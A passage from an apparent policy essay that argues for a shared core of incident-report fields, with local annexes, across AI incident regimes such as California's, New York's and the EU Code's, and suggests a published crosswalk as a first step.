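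In a common core with local annexes, every authority would ask the same few questions in the same format and then add its own. The six governments' "common set of data" would be such a core for cybersecurity, and Dixon and Frase's standard components for AI incidents are similar. California's annex could cover internal use and the legal category, while the Code's could cover failed safeguards, near misses and the recommendation to the authorities. Legislatures would keep their own triggers and deadlines, so they would have far less to negotiate than with one common form.

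The main objection is that authorities might agree only on a core too small to be useful. All five instruments already include the date, the description and the harm type, but an official can't learn from them how many people were hurt or whether the danger has passed. If the annexes then grew every year, companies would again have to complete several different forms that shared only the core fields.

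Even so, a common core seems the best of the three, and authorities could build much of it without new statutes. The Commission can still revise both of its templates, New York's office can add fields by rule, and Cal OES could at least add optional questions to its portal. A published crosswalk would be a sensible start, because writing one would show the authorities which fields they could easily agree on and which, like "users affected", they would have to redefine.
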